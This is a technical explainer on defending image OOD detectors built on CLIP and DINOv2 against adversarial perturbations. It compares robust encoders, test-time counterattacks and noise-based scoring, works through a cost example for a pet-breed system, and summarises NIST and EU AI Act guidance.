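Most of these results come from 32-by-32-pixel images and networks trained for a single task. The few tests on larger datasets gave mixed results. With TinyImageNet as the task and ε = 4/255, ATD's AUROC fell from 88.3% to 63.5% when the attacker altered both groups, while that of ALOE with MSP fell from 57.5% to 0.5%. On the full ImageNet-1k at the same budget, AROS's AUROC fell from 78.3% to 69.2% with textures as the outliers and from 84.6% to 75.3% with iNaturalist. Robust detection is therefore possible on ordinary photographs with 1,000 labels,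 but AROS's clean results are well below those of the best undefended detectors.

Users of foundation models would prefer to keep the backbone frozen and train only a robust detector on top. Two experiments suggest that this gives limited protection. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues replaced ATD's robust feature extractor with an ordinary one, AUROC with both groups attacked fell from 69.3% to 2.9%. AROS fell less without its adversarially trained backbone, but still dropped from 80.1% to 56.7% on CIFAR-10, and from 69.2% to 36.0% on ImageNet-1k against textures. If an attack can move the embedding almost anywhere, the layers above it receive little reliable information.

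CLIP's broad pretraining does not make up for this. Mirzaei and colleagues tested PLP, a 2023 detector built on a pretrained CLIP model. With CIFAR-10 as the task, its AUROC fell from 98.4% on clean images to 0.1% when they attacked both groups at 8/255.

Training on attacked outliers also makes it harder to change the labels. Zero-shot CLIP can take on a new label such as "bicycle" without retraining, but a network that has learned from thousands of attacked outliers to be unsure about bicycles must be retrained. Adversarially training only the encoder, without a list of labels, avoids this problem, and researchers have already produced robust versions of CLIP and DINOv2.

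## What can users do if they cannot retrain the model?

Users who lack the resources for adversarial training can download an encoder that someone else has trained to resist attacks, or keep their ordinary encoder and change how the system processes each image.

### Downloading a robust encoder

TeCoA (2022) and FARE (2024) both fine-tune CLIP's image encoder on images that PGD has altered. TeCoA uses the correct labels of the training images. It looks for encoder weights that minimise

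average over images of max [ −log p(y | x + δ) ]

Here p is the softmax over the image's similarities to the label sentences, and y is the correct label. FARE, the method from *Robust CLIP*, needs no labels and minimises

average over images of max ‖f(x + δ) − f₀(x)‖²

where f₀ is the original encoder and f is the one in training. FARE therefore teaches the new encoder to give an attacked image the embedding that the original encoder gave the clean one. This is almost the exact opposite of the Away From Start attack.

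FARE keeps the new embeddings close to the old ones, so the user can keep using CLIP's text encoder and the same label sentences. It also works on models without a text encoder. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) used it to train the first robust DINO models, including a version of DINOv2, on ImageNet at ε = 4/255, and published their models. A user who switches to such an encoder should set a new detector threshold and recompute any stored embeddings, because the new embeddings are not identical to the old ones.

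The experiment closest to OOD detection tested a content filter that labelled each image safe, unsafe or borderline by copying the label of its nearest neighbour among 1,500 stored images. The attacker knew the encoder but not the stored images, and moved each image's embedding towards those of 16 other images from the opposite class. The table shows the share of images labelled correctly before and after an attack at 8/255. The DINO here is the 2021 predecessor of DINOv2.

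| Encoder | Unsafe, clean | Unsafe, attacked | Safe, clean | Safe, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 91.6% | 4.2% | 89.4% | 1.0% |
| CLIP with TeCoA | 79.0% | 70.4% | 74.2% | 46.6% |
| CLIP with FARE | 92.2% | 75.0% | 88.6% | 50.6% |
| DINO | 86.8% | 12.7% | 79.0% | 4.8% |
| DINO with FARE | 84.4% | 67.1% | 80.2% | 54.6% |

FARE gave much better protection with little loss on clean images, even though the attack had twice the budget used in training. But the filter only sorts images into known groups and does not have to reject unfamiliar ones. An embedding that is harder for an attack to shift should help any detector built on it, including MCM, but these figures do not measure how much.

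Croce and colleagues also combined the FARE encoder with a content filter that LAION used on its image collection. Under attack, LAION's filter alone caught 28.2% of unsafe images, the FARE encoder alone caught 82.8%, and the two together caught 91.0%. But the combination let through only 9.3% of attacked safe images, compared with 56.4% for the FARE encoder alone. The combination presumably flags an image when either part does, so an attacker who wants a safe image flagged only has to fool the weaker part. Adding a second detector can likewise protect against OOD→ID attacks while making ID→OOD attacks easier.

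Robust encoders usually classify clean images less accurately than standard ones. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, fine-tuned CLIP with both methods at an attack budget of 4/255 and tested it on 16 datasets. Average accuracy on clean images fell from 61.5% to 46.2% with FARE and 35.6% with TeCoA. Under attack at the same budget, it was 3.7% with FARE and 10.0% with TeCoA. On OxfordPets, the FARE version labelled 70.1% of clean images correctly and 0.3% of attacked ones. These versions may be weaker than the published encoders because Xing and colleagues trained them on TinyImageNet, which is much smaller than ImageNet.

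### Counterattacking each image

Xing and colleagues propose leaving CLIP's weights alone and altering each incoming image instead. They call the method test-time counterattacks, or TTC. It relies on an oddity of images that PGD has altered to cause a wrong label: a little random noise moves their embeddings less than it moves those of clean images. The system adds noise n to the image and measures the relative shift

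s = ‖f(x + n) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖

If s is at least 0.2, the system treats the image as clean and classifies the noisy copy. If s is lower, it treats the image as a suspected attack and runs PGD itself, usually for two steps, to push the embedding away from its current position. This uses the idea behind Away From Start as a defence, on the assumption that the attacker has put the embedding in a bad place and almost any move away will help.

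At 1/255, TTC raised average accuracy on attacked images from 2.7% to 39.2%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 61.5% to 59.8%. At 4/255, with five counterattack steps, accuracy on attacked images rose from 0.1% to 20.6%. Using five steps reduced clean accuracy much more on some tasks, such as OxfordPets, where it fell from 87.4% to 64.7%.

The attacker in these tests did not know about the defence. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) describes this as the standard way to evaluate such methods, with researchers building the attack on ordinary CLIP and then switching the defence on. Xing and colleagues outline a tailored attack, which includes one step of the counterattack in its objective, but give no results for it. TTC can fail even without a tailored attack. *TTP* (2025) reports that TTC's accuracy averaged only 6.8% under a strong attack, mainly because it did not recognise the attacked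 images.

Several later methods modify the counterattack. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) makes its direction more varied, and *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) guides it with several views of the image.

*ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) corrects the image's embedding directly. It flips the image, rotates it by four angles and records how the embedding shifts each time. If the five shifts point in nearly the same direction, ATAC treats the image as attacked and uses their average to move the embedding back. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, it raised average accuracy on attacked images from 0.1% to 80.9% over 13 datasets.

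That figure needs caution, because ATAC's average accuracy on clean images was only about 60%. On Country211, where the task is to name the country where a photograph was taken, it labelled 65.6% of attacked images correctly but only 16.5% of clean ones. This is probably because the attacker used the correct label to compute the perturbation, which therefore points away from that label and reveals it. Su and Balogh acknowledge that their method exploits a flaw in this kind of attack. They report that it still beats other defences against attacks without the flaw, and that it keeps some robustness against adaptive attacks. Away From Start uses no label, and a bicycle in a pet-breed task has no correct label to reveal, so ATAC would probably do less well against the attacks on OOD detectors.

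Most of these defences also need a strength setting that suits the attack, which the user cannot know in advance. Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026), in *ReACT-CLIP*, estimate it separately for each image. Their system embeds several noisy copies, averages them into an anchor a, and moves the original embedding f towards the anchor and past it:

f′ = f + α(a − f), with α greater than 1

Stronger attacks need noisier copies. To choose the noise level σ, the system compares how far the embedding shifts under weak noise and under strong noise:

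r = (shift under strong noise − shift under weak noise) / shift under weak noise

σ = 0.03 + 0.042 r

If weak noise moves the embedding by 0.1 and strong noise moves it by 0.3, r is 2 and σ is 0.114. A second check tests whether the predicted probabilities change when the system slightly transforms the image, which helps the system avoid altering clean images. Accuracy on attacked images stayed at about 60% over 12 datasets for attack budgets from 1/255 to 16/255. But Malik and colleagues also built their attacks against the model without the defence. An attacker who knew about the defence could try to keep r low, so that the system applied too weak a correction or none.

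All these results measure classification accuracy, and none of the methods was designed for images outside the task.

### Scoring noisy copies

ROSS, the 2026 method by Stoica and colleagues, adds noise to protect the OOD detector itself. It works with any existing detector score and any trained classifier:

1. Make 25 copies of the image and add different random noise to each.
2. Compute the detector score of every copy.
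3. Take the median score m, and the median distance d of the scores from m.
4. If m is above a confidence threshold c, add a bonus that is larger when d is small.

The threshold c is the median score that 95% of clean, held-out ID images exceed. The final score is

min(m, c) + max(0, m − c) · (1 + λ/d)

with λ = 0.05. Suppose c is 0.60 and an image has a median score of 0.80. If its scores hardly vary, with d = 0.02, the final score is 0.60 + 0.20 × 3.5 = 1.30. If they vary more, with d = 0.10, it is 0.60 + 0.20 × 1.5 = 0.90. An image with a median of 0.50 keeps its score of 0.50 however stable it is. Without this condition, the bonus would also reward OOD images whose scores are low but steady.

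The median helps because the attacker has to change the scores of at least 13 of the 25 copies and cannot predict the noise. The bonus seems to matter less. An image's final score is above c exactly when its median is, so the bonus only changes the order of images that score above c. On clean ImageNet photographs, the full method and the plain median both had an AUROC of 84.2%. On CIFAR-10, the full method did somewhat better than the plain median with some scores.

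The next table shows AUROC for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, averaged over six OOD datasets. Score-lowering attacks alter ID images, and score-raising attacks alter OOD images. A higher AUROC is better for the defender in both cases. GEN is based on the entropy of the classifier's probabilities, and fDBD estimates how far an embedding is from the class boundaries.

| Score | Lowering, alone | Lowering, with ROSS | Raising, alone | Raising, with ROSS |
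|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 27.9% | 52.3% | 3.8% | 52.7% |
| Energy | 20.8% | 57.0% | 3.2% | 51.2% |
| GEN | 26.0% | 56.9% | 3.5% | 54.3% |
| fDBD | 35.5% | 59.1% | 17.9% | 58.8% |

ROSS prevents a complete collapse, but its best AUROC against score-raising attacks, 58.8%, is close to chance. At the usual threshold, the version with that result accepted 82.0% of the attacked OOD images. AROS, which relies on adversarial training, reached 80.1% at the same budget in a harder test. ROSS was more useful against small perturbations, with an AUROC of 81.0% for fDBD under score-raising attacks at 2/255. With CIFAR-100 as the task, every version of ROSS scored below 45% at 8/255.

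ROSS protects about equally against both kinds of attack. PRO, an earlier method, alters each image to lower its score before deciding. Combined with fDBD on CIFAR-10, it had an AUROC of 54.1% against score-lowering attacks at 8/255 but 19.6% against score-raising ones. ODIN alters images in the opposite direction, and which attack hurt it more depended on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, it did much worse against score-raising attacks. On CIFAR-100 at 4/255, its AUROC was slightly lower against score-lowering attacks, at 27.8% compared with 31.4%. (These figures are from the paper's table; its text swaps them.)

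More noise gives more protection but makes clean images harder to judge. The table shows how ROSS with GEN performed on CIFAR-10 at four noise levels.

| Standard deviation of the noise | FPR95, clean | AUROC, clean | AUROC, score-raising attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 32.2% | 91.2% | 18.9% |
| 0.05 | 36.1% | 89.6% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 45.8% | 84.7% | 54.3% |
| 0.25 | 82.1% | 58.8% | 50.5% |

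Stoica and colleagues use a noise level of 0.1 and describe the loss on clean images as minimal. But at that setting the detector accepts 45.8% of unaltered OOD images, compared with 32.2% at the lowest noise level, which is a large increase in errors for a system that is rarely attacked.

The main attacks follow the gradient of the underlying score, such as MSP, and ignore the noisy copies. In an appendix, Stoica and colleagues describe an adaptive attack that targets ROSS by averaging gradients over random noise. It was weaker than the ordinary attack, leaving the AUROC about 3 points higher. They argue that the underlying score gives the attacker a more precise gradient when the noise is this small. They tested the adaptive attack only on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, with 5 noisy copies instead of 25. Gradient-free attacks also failed to lower the ROSS score reliably at budgets up to 8/255.

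These results are encouraging, but the evidence is limited. An attacker who knows the defence can always fall back on the ordinary attack, so if an adaptive attack does worse than the ordinary one, the researchers may just have designed it poorly. All the attacks were on small ResNet-18 networks, so the results may not carry over to CLIP or DINOv2.

### Cleaning DINOv2 embeddings

Khan and Krawczyk tested a defence on a frozen foundation model in a study of factory inspection, *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025, revised 2026). They looked at detectors that learn what a normal product looks like from one to eight photographs and flag anything unusual. This resembles OOD detection with a single ID class, although the OOD images usually show the same product with a defect.

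The detector uses the smallest DINOv2 model, ViT-S/14. It divides a photograph into about 1,000 patches and scores each patch by the distance from its embedding to the nearest patch embedding from the normal photographs. The image's anomaly score is the average of the highest 1% of patch scores, or about ten patches.

A nearest-neighbour score is hard to attack because the nearest neighbour can change at every PGD step, which makes the gradient erratic. Khan and Krawczyk therefore used 50 more photographs of normal products to train a small network, DistanceProbe, which takes a patch's embedding and predicts its nearest-neighbour distance. The predictions ranked patches in nearly the same order as the real distances, and PGD could follow the network's smooth gradient. The attack raised the scores of normal patches and lowered those of defective ones, so the detector tended to rate normal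 products as more unusual than defective ones.

Their defence has two parts. PatchShift scores eight views of the image, seven of them shifted by a random amount of up to 7 pixels in each direction, and takes the median score at each position. The shifts disrupt the perturbation's alignment with the 14-pixel patches into which DINOv2 divides the image. FeaturePurifier is a small network h that corrects each patch embedding before the comparison. Khan and Krawczyk train it on the few normal photographs by minimising the average of

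‖h(p′) − p‖² + ‖h(p) − p‖²

where p is the embedding of a clean patch and p′ is the embedding of the same patch after noise or an attack. The first term teaches the network to undo changes, and the second teaches it to leave clean embeddings alone.

The table gives AUROC for distinguishing normal products from defective ones, with four normal photographs per product and ε = 8/255. The adaptive attack averages its gradient over ten random shifts and passes it through FeaturePurifier.

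| Dataset | Undefended, clean | Undefended, attacked | Defended, clean | Defended, ordinary attack | Defended, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec-AD | 97.5% | 25.8% | 97.7% | 76.2% | 67.1% |
| VisA | 91.2% | 24.9% | 89.5% | 61.8% | 62.5% |
| MPDD | 78.7% | 32.1% | 76.3% | 59.4% | 55.4% |

The defence barely reduces performance on clean images, and a defended detector does better under the adaptive attack than an undefended one does under the ordinary attack. But an AUROC of 55.4% is hardly better than guessing, so the abstract's phrase "holding under adaptive attack" overstates the result. The adaptive attack was slightly weaker than the ordinary one on VisA, which suggests that a better attack is possible.

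FeaturePurifier provides nearly all the protection. Under the ordinary attack on MVTec-AD, it reached 78.4% alone, compared with 53.7% for PatchShift alone and 76.2% for both. PatchShift mainly helped locate the defect within the image, which may not matter to a user who only needs to accept or reject images. However, Khan and Krawczyk report results against adaptive attacks only for the combination, so FeaturePurifier may be easier to defeat by itself.

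Adding normal photographs also helped. On MVTec-AD, AUROC under the ordinary attack rose from 65.1% with one photograph to 82.6% with eight. But a defender with a full training set and the means to retrain can sometimes do better. PatchGuard, an adversarially trained detector, reached 75.8% on VisA and 70.6% on MPDD, but only 68.3% on MVTec-AD.

The smallest backbone was the most robust. With the defence on, ViT-S/14 had an AUROC of 76.2% under the ordinary attack, compared with 68.0% for ViT-B/14 and 69.8% for ViT-L/14. Khan and Krawczyk suggest that larger models amplify small changes as they pass through more layers. Alternatively, FeaturePurifier may have trouble learning to correct longer embeddings from only four photographs. The comparison covered only MVTec-AD and did not use the adaptive attack. Inkawhich et al. and Pulfer et al. also reached different results on model size, so the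 comparison is weak grounds for choosing a small model.

### Comparing the options

The evidence for these options differs as much as their cost does.

| Option | Extra computing | Effect on clean images | What the attacker knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| FARE encoder | None per image | Little change in content filtering, lower classification accuracy | The encoder, but not the stored images |
| TTC | About 5.7 times as long per image | Accuracy falls by 1.8 to 5.5 points | Nothing about the defence |
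| ATAC | About 5.1 times as long per image | Accuracy falls by about 2.4 points | Nothing about the defence in the main tests |
| ROSS | 25 passes through the model | AUROC of 84.7%, compared with 91.2% at the lowest noise level | The underlying score, plus one small adaptive test |
| PatchShift and FeaturePurifier | 8 passes, plus training a small network | AUROC changes by between +0.2 and −2.4 points | The whole defence |

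The times for TTC and ATAC come from Su and Balogh, who ran both on the same graphics card. They also timed R-TPT, which adjusts CLIP's text prompts for each image. R-TPT took about 250 times as long as ordinary CLIP and reached 33.1% accuracy under attack.

The 25 passes in ROSS can take far less than 25 times as long as one pass. On CIFAR images, a consumer graphics card processed the copies together, and the time per image rose only from 9.6 to 11.4 milliseconds. A large backbone leaves much less spare capacity on the card, so the slowdown could be closer to 25 times.

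PatchShift and FeaturePurifier have the best evidence, because Khan and Krawczyk measured a detector on a frozen foundation model and gave the attacker access to the whole defence. But they tested only one narrow kind of task, and the protection was modest. The FARE encoder looks more promising for general use. It makes the embedding harder to alter, which should protect against both kinds of attack, and it adds no computation per image. Its weakness is accuracy on clean images, which users can measure on their own task before switching.

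A user can also combine a robust encoder with a defence that works on each image. Xing and colleagues added TTC to a FARE encoder. This raised average accuracy under attack at 1/255 from 20.0% to 33.9% and lowered accuracy on clean images by only 1.1 points. The attacker in that test knew about the robust encoder but, again, not about the counterattack.

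## What does this mean for using a public vision model on a fixed list of labels?

The harm from an attack depends on what the system does after the detector accepts or rejects an image. The system either discards a rejected image or sends it to a person. It files an accepted image under one of the task's labels, usually without anyone looking at it.

### What each error leads to

Suppose a factory uses a classifier to name known types of defect, and an ID→OOD attack makes the detector reject a photograph of a cracked part. If the software discards rejected images, the factory misses the crack. If it sends them to an inspector, the inspector will probably find the crack, but the line slows down. Other inspection systems, including the one that Khan and Krawczyk tested, have the normal product as their only known class and raise an alarm when they reject an image. In these systems, an OOD→ID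 attack hides a defect, and an ID→OOD attack causes false alarms that stop good products.

In a content filter, the labels may be the forbidden categories. An ID→OOD attack then gets a forbidden picture published if the filter allows pictures it does not recognise. An OOD→ID attack gets harmless pictures blocked or, as in the Clarifai scenario, wastes moderators' time.

In a system that counts aircraft in aerial photographs, an ID→OOD attack removes an aircraft from the count, and an OOD→ID attack adds one that does not exist. The attacker's main difficulty is getting access to the image. Inkawhich and colleagues altered digital files, but someone on the ground can change only the scene being photographed. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) notes in its guide *Adversarial Machine Learning* that physical changes have to remain effective across different distances,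 angles, lighting and cameras. An attacker who can alter the files between the camera and the classifier avoids this problem.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

The same guide separates attacks by real offenders from demonstrations by researchers. In the second half of 2020, the face recognition service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks. People wore masks or used deepfakes or pictures of someone else to try to claim unemployment benefits. In 2022, US prosecutors said a man in New Jersey had worn wigs to get fake driver's licences verified, as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

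Another case, involving a commercial detector of phishing web pages, is closer to the systems discussed here because the detector sent images it was uncertain about to security analysts. Researchers found 100 adversarial images among 4,600 of these. The attackers had used simple methods that don't need gradients, such as cropping, masking and blurring. The count is a poor estimate of how common such attacks are, because the analysts would not have seen any altered page that the detector classified as harmless with high confidence.

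NIST lists the successful attacks on Cylance's malware detector and Proofpoint's email filter as researchers' demonstrations. None of NIST's real-world cases involves PGD against an OOD detector on a foundation model, so the success rates for those attacks still come from laboratory tests. Real attackers have already used crops and blurs, so a user should test these as well as PGD.

### An illustrative day

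A pet-breed system that uses OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 with MCM might receive 9,000 pet photographs and 1,000 unrelated images in a day. Its threshold is set to reject 5% of the pet photographs. If the detector accepts 3% of the unrelated images, close to the 2.8% average over the four image collections that Inkawhich and colleagues tested, it rejects 450 pet photographs and 970 unrelated images, 1,420 in all.

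Now suppose an attacker alters 100 of the pets and replaces 100 of the outsiders with attack images, building both kinds on two LAION models without using ViT-L/14 itself. Perturbations that Inkawhich and colleagues built this way at ε = 16/255 made ViT-L/14 reject 97.4% of pet photographs. The model also accepted 69.4% of their OOD→ID images, which started as random noise. The acceptance rate could be higher or lower for images made by altering photographs.

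| | Ordinary day | Day with the attack | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets rejected | 450 | 542 | +92 |
| Outsiders rejected | 970 | 904 | −66 |
| All rejections | 1,420 | 1,446 | +26 |
| Outsiders accepted | 30 | 96 | +66 |

The total rises by only 26 because one attack raises it and the other lowers it. Chance alone gives the daily total a standard deviation of about 21, even if the numbers of pets and outsiders never change. Receiving 28 more ordinary outsiders and 28 fewer pets would raise the total just as much. An attacker could cancel the rise by attacking about 139 outsiders for every 100 pets.

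The number of outsiders with a breed label has more than tripled. These wrong entries are hard to notice because ViT-L/14 already gets the breed wrong for 7% of unaltered pets, or 630 on an ordinary day. The detector rejects only 450 pets, so at least 180 of those 630 pass it.

The number of pets among the rejected images is a better warning sign than the total number of rejections. It rises by 92, more than four times its usual standard deviation of about 21. But someone has to look at the rejected images to notice this, and an attack on ten pets would add only about nine, well within normal variation.

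### Six design choices

The table compares six choices for a system like this one.

| Choice | Effect on ID→OOD attacks | Effect on OOD→ID attacks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | Wrong labels replace rejections | None needed, as every outsider gets a label | 1,000 wrong entries a day in the example |
| Stricter threshold | Makes them easier | Stops some transferred images | More rejections of genuine images |
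| Human review of rejections | Recovers the images | None | About four hours of work a day in the example |
| Full fine-tuning | Stops most attacks on the final embedding | Untested | Labelled images, computing and less flexible labels |
| Small task-specific model | Attacker cannot download the target | Attacker cannot download the target | Labelled images and weaker detection of outsiders |
| Less common backbone | Little at 16/255, more at small budgets | Little evidence | Possibly labelled images, and less testing by others |

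Without the detector, about 94 of the 100 attacked pets would enter the system under a wrong breed, because ViT-L/14 gave the right breed for only 6% of them under the same perturbations. All 1,000 outsiders would also get a breed, with or without an attack. On an ordinary day, the detector prevents 970 wrong entries and wrongly rejects 450 pets, so it is worth having unless a wrong rejection is more than about twice as bad as a wrong entry. If only 100 outsiders arrived each day, it would prevent 97 wrong entries and still wrongly reject at least 450 pets, and the user might do better without it.

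Raising the threshold enough to reject a typical noise image that now passes would mean rejecting about 2,500 of the 9,000 pets instead of 450. It would also help an attacker who wants pets rejected, because a smaller drop in their scores would be enough.

Human review works well against ID→OOD attacks, since an altered beagle still looks like a beagle to a person. At ten seconds per image, reviewing 1,420 rejected images takes about four hours. But the reviewers never see the outsiders that were accepted. Checking a random 500 of the accepted images would turn up about two outsiders on an ordinary day and six on the day of the attack, too small a difference to be conclusive in one day. An attacker can also overload the reviewers, since every 1,000 attacked pet images would add about two and a half hours of work.

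Fine-tuning the whole backbone stopped most of Pulfer and colleagues' attacks, while LoRA, which takes less compute, gave almost no protection. But Ban and Dong's attack on the first layer still worked after full fine-tuning. Neither study measured how often a detector rejected the attacked images.

Training a small model only for the task removes the attacker's easiest route, downloading the target model. Attacks built on another model could still work against it, since researchers have used CLIP to fool other classifiers. The small model may also be worse at detecting ordinary images that fall outside the label list, because training only on the task's classes does little to teach a network what distinguishes them from anything else.

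Choosing a less common backbone may not reduce accuracy. The larger of the two ConvNeXt models that Inkawhich and colleagues tested labelled 94.1% of unaltered pets correctly, compared with 93.0% for ViT-L/14. But it still rejected 95.3% of the attacked pets, so switching to it would have saved only about two of the 100 images in the example. The choice matters more if the attacker must keep the changes small, because later studies found that attacks with smaller changes transferred much less well between models.

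For a user who cannot retrain anything, the most useful step is probably to review the rejected images and record what they contain. This recovers most of the wrongly rejected images and gives some warning of a large attack. It does almost nothing to stop OOD→ID attacks, so the user needs another defense against those, such as limiting who can submit images.

### Do detectors answer the right question?

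All these choices rely on the detector being basically suited to its job. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that most detectors are not, even when nobody is attacking them. They mainly criticize detectors built on a classifier trained only on the task's own classes. Such detectors test whether an image's embedding is unusual or whether the classifier's prediction is uncertain, but the user wants to know whether the image belongs to the task at all.

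Li and colleagues trained a small network to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. When they showed it dogs, the dogs' embeddings overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 53.7%. The training had not required the network to learn the difference between dogs and cats.

MSP fails for a different reason. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several categories, so a classifier can reasonably have low confidence in any one label. Confidence-based scores separated these photographs from images outside ImageNet's categories with an AUROC of only about 60%. They also did no better than chance on pictures of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet category but did not lower the classifiers' confidence.

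The problem shrinks slowly as models get larger. To estimate how much error would remain, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the embeddings of both task images and outsiders. A real user could not do this without having the outsiders in advance. Even with the largest DINOv2, the classifier's AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect on a difficult set of outsiders. They call this error irreducible, but it is a limit only for linear classifiers, and a more flexible classifier might do better.

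Actual detectors did even worse, largely because there was no way to tell in advance which directions in the embedding space would matter. When the researchers used the out-of-distribution images to choose the directions, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 points on average. But directions chosen for one set of these images made detection worse on others.

Modeling the task's own images more accurately is not enough either. Suppose a measurement averages 0 for task images and 2 for outsiders, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. A detector based only on the task images has to treat −2 and +2 alike, because the two values are equally rare among those images. But +2 is about 7 times as common among outsiders as among task images, while −2 is about 400 times rarer among outsiders.

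Adding an "anything else" class to the classifier can help, but it may miss objects unlike the examples used to train it. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It learned to reject bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) concludes that detectors trained on labelled outsiders tend to do better than others but need training data with good coverage.

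CLIP has learned about far more than the task's classes. *What Remains OOD?* (2026) therefore treats a concept as unfamiliar to a model only if the image's similarity to the concept's name is at or below a threshold set for that model, whether or not the name is on the task's list. Lee and colleagues argue that this breadth gives detectors that use text an advantage over image-only methods, because they can compare the image with named alternatives as well as with the task's labels.

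The mislabelled ImageNet photographs that Rozumnyi and colleagues collected support the reply up to a point. Averaged over eight CLIP-style models, adding the true names of the objects outside the fixed list cut the share wrongly accepted from 77.8% to 13.8%, so most of the error was reducible for these models. But with the best word list that a user could have made in practice, the models still wrongly accepted 58.6%.

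Some of the apparent failure may also come from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose out-of-distribution examples included a class from the training data. Correcting this raised AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%. The paper presents this result as complementing the 2025 argument, not refuting it.

The reply therefore weakens the argument when CLIP is given good competing words, but not for every foundation model. MCM uses only the task's labels, so it gains nothing from CLIP's wider vocabulary. A linear probe on DINOv2 has no vocabulary, although DINOv2's embeddings are much richer than those of a network trained on three classes.

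Better labels would not stop an attacker. Fort's attack defeated a CLIP detector that had the correct names of the out-of-distribution classes, because the detector still relied on an embedding that the attacker could change.

A detector is useful for filtering out ordinary images that fit none of the labels, especially ones that look very different from the task's images, but it is poor protection against deliberate attacks. If wrongly accepting a single image would cause serious harm, the system needs a check that does not rely on the same embedding, such as a person or a second sensor.

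Li and colleagues also advise users to decide whether they want detection at all. A factory that changes its lighting usually wants the new photographs labeled correctly rather than rejected. Training a classifier to be unsure about sample outliers can make those labels less accurate. In Li and colleagues' tests, it lowered accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects whose appearance had changed.

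### What official guidance asks for

In its voluntary 2025 guide, NIST asks developers to test defences against strong adaptive attacks, because researchers have repeatedly broken defences that had passed weaker tests. By that standard, a supplier who reports only a detector's AUROC on unaltered images has not tested its security. NIST names adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as the most promising defences, but warns that each reduces accuracy or requires more computing. It also cites research showing that detecting adversarial images is as hard as classifying them correctly, so there is reason not to expect too much from a separate alteration detector.

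More practical advice is on its way. In January, NIST (2026) published an outline of security controls for organisations that use or fine-tune predictive AI, a category that includes image classifiers. The proposed controls include threat modelling, penetration testing, continuous monitoring, fail-safe procedures, restricting inputs to trusted sources and recording where components came from. For the pet-breed system, this could mean accepting photographs only from registered users, documenting the source of the backbone, and deciding in advance what to do if the review queue suddenly grows. The outline's two worked cases are predictive maintenance and screening job applicants, so it has no advice specific to vision.

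NIST plans to finish the series in 2027. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, the project's web page, the January outline was still the only version of these controls on October 20, 2026. (The project changed its name that month, after an executive order told US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".)

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is binding, but it covers only systems the Act classifies as high-risk. These systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and their instructions must state how accurate they are. Where appropriate, they must also include measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including inputs designed to make a model err. The article sets no minimum success rate and does not require an OOD detector.

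These duties fall on the provider, which can be a company that builds a system on a downloaded backbone and sells it under its own name. An organisation that only uses a high-risk system has different duties under Article 26, including following the provider's instructions, assigning competent people to oversee the system and monitoring how it works. A pet-breed app would not normally count as high-risk, but an inspection system might if it is a safety component of a regulated product. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover some aerial-imagery systems.
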